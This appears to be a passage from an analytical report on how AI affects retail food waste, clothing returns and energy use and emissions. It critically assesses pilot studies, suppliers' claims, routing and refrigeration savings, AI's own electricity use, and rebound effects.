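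*Identifying Drivers of Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (Wink, 2024) cites an older estimate that waste costs European grocers about 1.6% of net sales. If the example shop from the first section had that much waste and cut it by 14.8%, it would save about 24,000 a year before the software fee, and its gross margin per worker would rise by 0.8%.

But the case study describes no comparison group. The pilots took place during the pandemic, when demand swung sharply. One lasted 18 months and the other only eight weeks, short enough that a seasonal change could be mistaken for the software's effect. The two software suppliers also helped develop the analysis.

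The claim that all the pilot shops reduced their shrink is surprising too. If the change in waste varied across shops with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 90 of 1,300 shops would have wasted more, even with a true average fall of 14.8%.

A comparison group is especially important because factors other than the software also affect waste. At the European chain that Wink studied, waste varied with the weather, promotions and features of the shop, such as whether it had a kitchen. New shops also learn what local customers buy, which can reduce their waste by nearly two-thirds within two years, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *How Local Demand Learning Reduces Retail Food Waste* (2026). In a before-and-after test in new shops, that improvement would look like an effect of the software.

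The case study's national projection looks too high. It estimates that the whole grocery sector could prevent 907,372 tons of waste, but 14.8% of The Packer's total for 2024 is about 590,000 tons. The case study also attributes about a third of surplus food in retail to handling errors and equipment problems, which more accurate orders would do little to fix.

Independent studies that measure a full rollout against a comparison group are hard to find. Chain Store Age's *Albertsons deploys AI-based replenishment across all fresh departments* reports that the American grocer has introduced Afresh's software in its fresh departments nationwide. Albertsons therefore has no shops without the software to use as a comparison.

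### Suppliers' own claims

Software suppliers report larger effects. Afresh says its system typically reduces shrink by 20% to 25%, according to Developments Today's *A costly retail problem is becoming a data problem*. The company reportedly starts with trials in 10 to 20 shops and compares them with a control group over the same period. This design is better than a before-and-after comparison, but the trials are small. With 10 shops in each group and the same standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. Afresh's chief executive told The Packer that shops keep a full display but hold much less stock in the back room, which would reduce waste.

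RELEX Solutions, which sells ordering software, says spoilage typically falls by 10% to 40%. It cites the French grocer Franprix, where spoilage fell by 30% and stockouts by 67%. Improving both by this much takes either far better forecasting or a poor starting point. In the fresh-product example, the forecast error would have to fall by more than half to reduce leftovers by 30% and missed sales by 67%.

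Upshop's *Markdown Optimization in the Netherlands* claims that markdown software can cut the cost of shrink by 20% to 45%. This saving isn't comparable with a fall in spoilage, because a shop can reduce the cost by getting a better price for the same leftovers.

### Markdowns and waste bans

Sanders, one of the researchers in the electronic shelf label study, studied bread in 97 shops of Pick ’n Save, a Midwestern grocery chain. The data included prices, sales, production costs, shelf lives and the minute when each customer arrived, but not waste, according to UC San Diego's *Dynamic Pricing Superior to Organic Waste Bans in Preventing Climate Change*. Sanders inferred waste from sales, shelf lives and interviews with employees. These estimates suggest that the chain stocked its shelves more fully and wasted more bread when its profit margins were higher.

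Sanders estimated the effects of different policies by simulating a grocer that maximises profit. If the chain adjusted bread prices to its stock and the time left before expiry, waste would fall by 21% and gross margin would rise by 3%. A ban on sending organic waste to landfill, modelled as a rise in the disposal cost from $32 to $320 a ton, would reduce waste by only 4% and gross margin by about 1%.

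Disposal costs matter little because they are small compared with the cost of the food. For a half-kilo loaf, the tenfold rise adds about 15 cents. If each leftover unit of the fresh product cost the shop another 0.15, the best order would barely change and leftovers would fall by about 2%.

Sanders and colleagues later studied actual bans in American states. Together the bans reduced landfilled waste by no more than 3%, although the reduction in Massachusetts was 7%, according to UC San Diego's *New Study Reveals Food Waste Bans Ineffective in Reducing Landfill Waste*. ReFED (2024), an American organisation that works to reduce food waste, objects that the study measured all landfilled waste, not just food, and covered only policies from 2016 or earlier. The first objection matters a lot because, if food makes up a quarter of landfilled waste, a 3% fall in the total could be a 12% fall in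 food. The results also don't test the bread simulation, because a shop that composts its unsold bread sends less waste to landfill but still has just as much bread left over.

Markdowns also encourage shops to order more, which offsets some of the fall in waste. Texas McCombs presents the larger orders as an advantage because they are cheaper per unit. Suppose the fresh-product shop, using the better forecast, can sell half its leftovers at half price to people who wouldn't have paid the full price. If it still orders 93.9 units, waste halves from 6.8 units to 3.4. But each leftover now brings in 2.5 on average, so the most profitable order rises to 102 units, and waste falls only to 5.3 units, a drop of 22%.

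Discounted sales can also distort the next forecast. If a shop sells 90 units at full price and another 10 at a discount, software that counts all 100 as ordinary demand will order too many again. *Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables* (2026) warns of this error and finds that the effect of discounts varies between products, so a retailer can't apply one correction to all of them.

### Knowing how old the food is

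Software can't mark down ageing food without data on which items are about to expire. Standard barcodes contain no expiry date, and grocers' stock records are often wrong. *Inventory information frictions explain price rigidity in perishable groceries*, by Stamatopoulos, Chehrazi and Sanders, argues that these information gaps are a much better explanation than the cost of changing labels for why grocers rarely adjust prices.

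One study covered two European chains. A British chain introduced digital labels for 940 perishable products and changed prices 54% more often. A chain in the EU introduced digital labels together with barcodes that can hold expiry dates, and changed prices about nine and a half times as often as before (an 853% increase). The chains may have differed in other ways, and the frequency of price changes doesn't measure how much less food they threw away.

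Better data and pricing software should also be compared with simpler changes. INFORMS's *Smarter Shelf Strategy Can Boost Retail Profits and Cut Food Waste* (2026) reports a study of thousands of simulated scenarios, which found that better displays and better-timed discounts could cut waste by more than 20% without new technology. A trial of markdown software should therefore include a group of shops that follow a simple rule, such as 30% off on the day before expiry.

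### Unsold clothes and returned parcels

Pricing software can increase revenue while leaving more clothes unsold. In Zara's pilot, the share of cheaper clothes left unsold was about twice as high when software set the prices as when managers did, though the share of more expensive clothes left unsold was slightly lower. The software was designed to maximise revenue rather than clear the stock, but differences between the two countries in the pilot may also explain some of the gap.

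Faster trend forecasts could reduce the share of clothes that go unsold without reducing the number. Suppose a fashion company makes 100,000 garments a year and fails to sell 20% of them. Faster forecasts reduce the share to 15%, and the company launches more styles because each one is less risky. If output grows by 40%, unsold garments rise from 20,000 to 21,000. The pricing tests at Zara, Zalando and Rue La La can't show whether this happens, because they only tested prices for a given amount of stock.

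The same distinction applies to returns. In the cross-border platform's experiments, AI-written descriptions lowered the return rate by 3.9% but raised sales by 2.1%, so the value of returned goods fell by only about 2%. The platform's chatbot raised sales by about 16% without clearly changing the return rate, so the value of returned goods probably rose by about 16% too. Shops can often resell returned products, so a return is not necessarily waste, but someone still has to transport, check and repack the product.

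Size advice could have a larger effect on clothing returns. A customer who can't decide between two sizes may order both and send one back. If advice persuades them to order only the right size, it prevents a return without reducing final sales. The platform's experiments didn't isolate this effect. A retailer could do so by randomly choosing which customers see the advice and comparing how many items each group keeps and returns.

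### Waste that moves to suppliers or homes

A shop can reduce its own waste by leaving more unsold food with its suppliers. Suppose the fresh-product shop cuts its order from 113 units to 94 after the supplier has packed 113. Unless the supplier finds another buyer, it throws away the other 19. INFORMS's *Blockchain is Changing Grocery Shopping* (2025) reports that systems that track freshness along the supply chain reduce spoilage, but retailers may respond by ordering less, which can lower suppliers' profits. Over time, suppliers would probably produce less, which would eliminate the waste they had taken on from shops. They would adjust sooner if shops shared their forecasts before suppliers harvested or packed.

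A retailer's waste, measured in money, can fall just because another company takes on the cost. Under its main contract, the software company Shelf Engine pays for everything it orders and charges the retailer only for what customers buy. The retailer's waste by this measure then falls to zero, even if the shop throws away as much food as before. Shelf Engine still has a strong reason to order carefully, because it bears the loss.

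Filling online orders from shop shelves can have two opposing effects on waste, according to Amorim's *The introduction of online operations to brick-and-mortar grocery stores*. The extra sales make stock turn over faster, which reduces spoilage. But employees who pick the items with the latest expiry dates leave the older ones on the shelf for in-store customers.

Marked-down food is older, so customers have less time to eat it before it spoils. Suppose a shop marks down 10 kg of food that it would have thrown away and sells it all to customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. If they throw away 40% of it, the shop's records show 10 kg less waste, but total waste falls by only 6 kg.

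## Energy and emissions

AI can reduce a retailer's emissions by saving fuel in transport and electricity in buildings. But AI also uses electricity, and it adds emissions if it leads people to buy more. The net effect is

change in emissions = AI's own electricity + effect of changed sales volume − savings in transport and buildings.

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel they burn themselves, for example in their own vans, and leaks of refrigerant gas. Scope 2 covers the electricity they buy. Scope 3 covers everything else, including contractors' deliveries and the production and use of the goods they sell. Better routes reduce scope 1 emissions, or scope 3 if a contractor does the driving, while better control of fridges reduces scope 2. AI's own electricity falls under scope 2 if the retailer owns the computers and scope 3 if it rents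 them. For most retailers, most emissions come from the production and use of goods, which savings in transport and buildings don't reduce.

Suppose a retailer's emissions total 1,000 tonnes a year, and AI then reduces energy use in its buildings by 5% and transport energy per unit sold by 10%.

| Tonnes of CO2 | Before | With AI, same sales | With AI, 2% more units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using the goods | 900 | 900 | 918 |
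| Shops and warehouses | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Transport | 40 | 36 | 36.7 |
| AI's electricity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 993.5 | 1,012.2 |
| Per unit sold (before = 100) | 100 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

If sales grow by 2%, emissions per unit fall by 0.8% but total emissions rise by 1.2%. The rise is smaller for retail as a whole if the extra customers came from rivals. Preventing waste is more effective than the table suggests because it reduces the largest item. If the retailer could make the same sales with 0.6% fewer goods, it would save 5.4 tonnes, almost as much as it saves in buildings and transport combined.

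### Shorter routes and fuller lorries

The largest reported saving in retail transport comes from Walmart. *Optimizing Walmarts Supply Chain from Strategy to Execution* (2024) reports that new planning software for the company's American grocery lorries eliminated 108,000 routes and 33 million miles in fiscal year 2023. The company puts the savings at $91.5 million and 98.6 million pounds of CO2, or about 44,700 tonnes. Walmart (2024) gave similar figures, 30 million miles and 94 million pounds, when it began selling the software to other businesses as an AI product. Like UPS's ORION, the software relies on mathematical optimisation.

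The CO2 figure is equivalent to 3 pounds per mile, which is what a lorry emits at about 7.5 miles per gallon. Walmart therefore probably calculated it from the miles rather than from fuel records. The money saved comes to $2.77 a mile. Even at $5 a gallon, fuel would account for only $0.67 of that, so most of the saving must be in drivers' time and vehicles.

Avoided miles are always an estimate, because they depend on how far the lorries would have driven under the old plan. They also don't show whether total mileage fell. If Walmart's grocery sales grew enough, its lorries could have driven further than the year before despite the better routes.

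Part of the saving came from fuller lorries. Tucker (2023) reports that the software plans routes and loads together, and can work out in a millisecond how to pack a trailer. If a retailer moves 1,000 pallets a day, raising the load from 20 pallets per lorry to 22 cuts the number of trips from 50 to 46, or by 8%. The heavier lorries burn slightly more fuel per mile, but the retailer still saves most of that 8% in fuel.

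Fast delivery increases the distance driven per parcel because vans leave before they are full. If a van drives 100 km to deliver 150 parcels the next day, but 80 km to deliver 60 parcels the same day, the distance per parcel doubles. A retailer could use AI to place its stock closer to customers and then lose the whole fuel saving by promising faster delivery.

### Cooling buildings and food

The best test of AI cooling took place in two commercial buildings, not shops. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the existing control rules. The system recommended cooling-plant settings, such as target temperatures, every five minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the system returned control to the existing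 rules whenever it had no safe option. The survey describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

These percentages apply only to the cooling plant. If cooling accounts for 20% of a building's electricity, the saving is about 2% to 3% of the total.

Refrigeration often makes up more than half of a supermarket's energy costs, according to *Smart energy management as a means towards improved energy efficiency* (te Lindert, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues, 2018). *Online Combinatorial Optimization for Interconnected Refrigeration Systems* (2016) reports that commercial refrigeration uses 7% of the energy in America's commercial sector, and that supermarkets account for 56% of that. If every supermarket cut its refrigeration energy by 10%, the sector's energy use would therefore fall by about 0.4%.

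Live tests of AI refrigeration control in shops are hard to find. A 2016 paper proposes a control method that switched the cooling on and off 54% to 72% less often, but only in simulations, and less switching does not necessarily reduce energy use. Te Lindert and colleagues worked on measuring savings. They trained models on data from five Portuguese supermarkets to predict normal energy use, which a shop could compare with its actual use after a change.

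Carryover would distort a switchback test, which alternates between the old and new systems. If the new system saves electricity by letting the food warm slightly, the old system has to use extra electricity to cool it again, which makes the new system look more efficient than it is.

The financial gain would also be modest. If the example shop from the first section spends 100,000 a year on energy, half of it on refrigeration, a 10% saving on refrigeration is worth 5,000 a year. This saving raises value added but not gross margin.

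### The electricity AI uses

Companies report fairly similar energy use per chatbot answer. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for Google's median text prompt, 0.31 for Microsoft's and 0.34 for OpenAI's average query. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh.

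Other tasks use far more or far less. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment.

| Task | Typical energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a short text with a small model | 0.0023 Wh | 0.0011–0.0034 |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |

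The agent figure is the least certain, because it comes from two people's records of their own use. None of the figures includes training the models or making the hardware.

A shop chatbot that gives five short answers uses about 1.7 Wh. UPS expected its routing software, ORION, to save about 40 metres of driving per parcel, which is about 80 Wh of diesel for a van that burns 20 litres per 100 km. The chatbot uses very little energy compared with a delivery, but one agent task uses about as much as better routing saves on two parcels.

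Forecasting for a large retailer takes a lot of computing but relatively little electricity. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) estimates that a retailer of Walmart's size needs a billion forecasts, one for each product in each shop, and that LightGBM models would take 197,000 processor-hours to produce them. If each processor-hour uses 10 Wh and each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg of CO2, producing these forecasts every day would emit about 290 tonnes a year.

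The paper's own carbon measurements imply higher emissions. It calculates that testing fewer statistical models per product could save 108,286 tonnes a year, assuming 40 billion forecasts a day, with products forecast separately by postcode. At a billion forecasts a day, the saving would be about 2,700 tonnes a year. Testing fewer models cut computing time by about 70%, so the original system would emit roughly 3,800 tonnes a year at that volume.

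Even this higher figure is less than a tenth of the saving Walmart reports from its routes. If producing a kilogram of food emits 2 kg of CO2, the forecasting system would offset its own emissions by preventing about 7 kg of food waste a week in each of 5,000 shops.

Retailers can reduce the computing further by retraining their forecasting models less often. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten models on two retail datasets. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. The accuracy of single-number forecasts hardly changed, but forecasts of the range of demand got slightly worse.

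The choice of model has a larger effect on emissions. If the retailer used a large language model for its billion daily forecasts, at 0.34 Wh each, it would consume 124 gigawatt-hours a year and emit about 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is more than the emissions Walmart reported avoiding through better routes. Language models are better suited to tasks that a retailer performs less often, such as writing product descriptions.

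The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand. Electricity demand from data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025. The energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI more and giving it more demanding tasks.

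### When savings lead to more sales

Suppose AI reduces energy per parcel by 10% and the number of parcels grows by 12%. Total energy use then rises by 0.8%, because 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008.

This is a rebound effect only to the extent that the efficiency gain caused the growth, for example by making delivery cheaper. Its size is

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ saving with no change in volume.

| Growth in parcels without AI | Energy without AI (before = 100) | Energy with AI | Saving due to AI | Rebound |
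|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 112 | 100.8 | 10% | 0% |
| 7% | 107 | 100.8 | 5.8% | 42% |
| 0% | 100 | 100.8 | −0.8% | 108% |

Energy use rises by 0.8% in all three cases, so a company's reported total can't show how large the rebound was.

At Amazon, for example, revenue growth has outweighed gains in carbon efficiency. ESG Post's *Amazon reports emissions rise despite carbon efficiency gains* reports that emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen by 38% since 2019, while revenue has grown by 156%. Together, these figures imply that total emissions rose by about 59% (0.62 × 2.56 ≈ 1.59), close to the 58% in TTNews' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026). In 2025, the total rose from 69.5 million to 80.8 million tonnes. Emissions relative to the size of the business also rose, for the first time since Amazon began tracking them in 2019, according to McDonnell's *Amazon's rising carbon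 footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (2026).

Amazon's sustainability chief attributes the rise to new data centres, many of which serve other companies, so the total is a poor measure of its retail business. But delivery fuel and more parcels also contributed. The company's routing and stock-placement software may have made each delivery more efficient without offsetting the growth in parcels. The totals don't show how many of the extra parcels resulted from faster or cheaper delivery.

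In fast fashion, the extra emissions would come mainly from making more clothes. In the earlier example, faster forecasts reduced the share of garments left unsold from 20% to 15%, while output grew from 100,000 to 140,000 garments. If every garment takes the same energy to make, emissions per garment sold fall by 6% but total emissions rise by 40%. Evidence on whether this happens is missing. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of published research, found no studies that explicitly assess whether AI reinforces high-emission activities such as personalised consumption.

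### Studies of Chinese companies

Researchers have also compared energy use and emissions across firms, mostly companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges.

| Study | Measure of AI | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* | Value of machinery per employee | Fixed effects and instrumental variables, 2012–2024 | Energy use −2.0%, energy intensity −1.8%, carbon intensity −2.3% |
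| Wu and Zhou | AI adoption by listed firms | Fixed effects and difference-in-differences, 2010–2021 | Lower carbon intensity |
| Houde and Wang | AI adoption, from firm-level data | Before and after adoption | Lower carbon intensity |

Energy intensity and carbon intensity are a firm's energy use and emissions divided by its output or another measure of its size. When that measure is revenue, intensity changes with prices, as revenue productivity does. A firm that raises its prices by 2% and sells the same quantity of goods lowers its carbon intensity by about 2% without saving any energy. This reduction is as large as the effects in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* (2026).

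That study also finds a fall in total energy use, which higher prices alone can't explain. However, it measures AI use by machinery per employee, which is a poor measure. If a company has equipment worth 40 million and cuts its staff from 400 to 360, its measured AI use rises by 11% even if it owns no AI. A shrinking business may cut both staff and energy use, which would look like an energy saving from AI.

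*AI Adoption and Carbon Intensity* (Houde and Wang, 2026) is more relevant to retailers because it finds that AI adopters also managed their inventory more efficiently. An earlier summary, *AI Adoption and Carbon Emissions*, reported a rebound of about 50%, which would cancel about half of the emissions savings from lower carbon intensity. This estimate is best treated as provisional because the 2026 abstract omits it.

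Many similar studies count words such as "machine learning" in annual reports. This method can show whether firms that write more about AI later report lower emissions. As in the productivity studies, it can't distinguish between uses of AI or separate AI from other investments a firm makes at the same time. Fixed effects like those Wu and Zhou use don't solve either problem.

The emissions data can be just as indirect. *AI Adoption and the Carbon Rebound Effect* (Ying and Hai, 2026) uses the date of a company's first AI patent and 29,008 yearly records, but its data description lists the pollution and emissions data as industry-level. If researchers assign each firm a share of its industry's emissions based on its costs, a warehouse that cuts its electricity use by 10% will barely change its estimated emissions. The sample consists of industrial firms, and the machinery study is mainly about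 production equipment, so neither study measures the effect of AI in shops.

### The IEA and its critics

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI across the economy could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. Achieving these savings would depend on companies overcoming obstacles such as a lack of digital skills and poor data. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, AI's own energy use is growing faster than the use of AI to save energy.

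The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The upper end of that range would cancel the whole potential saving. The agency expects most of that growth to come in knowledge-based services, which use relatively little energy, and argues that energy policy and technology will matter much more.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a model of the economy and climate up to 2100. In their more modest scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and climate policy stays weak. Annual emissions in 2100 are 76.2 billion tonnes, compared with 61.8 billion without AI. The extra economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes and computing adds 9.9 billion, while direct uses of AI to cut emissions save about 8.3 billion. To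 cancel out the increase, those uses would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the whole economy by around 28%.

These results depend on uncertain assumptions about growth over 75 years, and a higher carbon price would change them considerably. The two analyses cover different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. They differ mainly on how much extra energy people will use if AI makes them richer. A narrower version of this question applies to retail, because customers who save money on delivery or groceries can spend it on more goods or on something else that uses energy.
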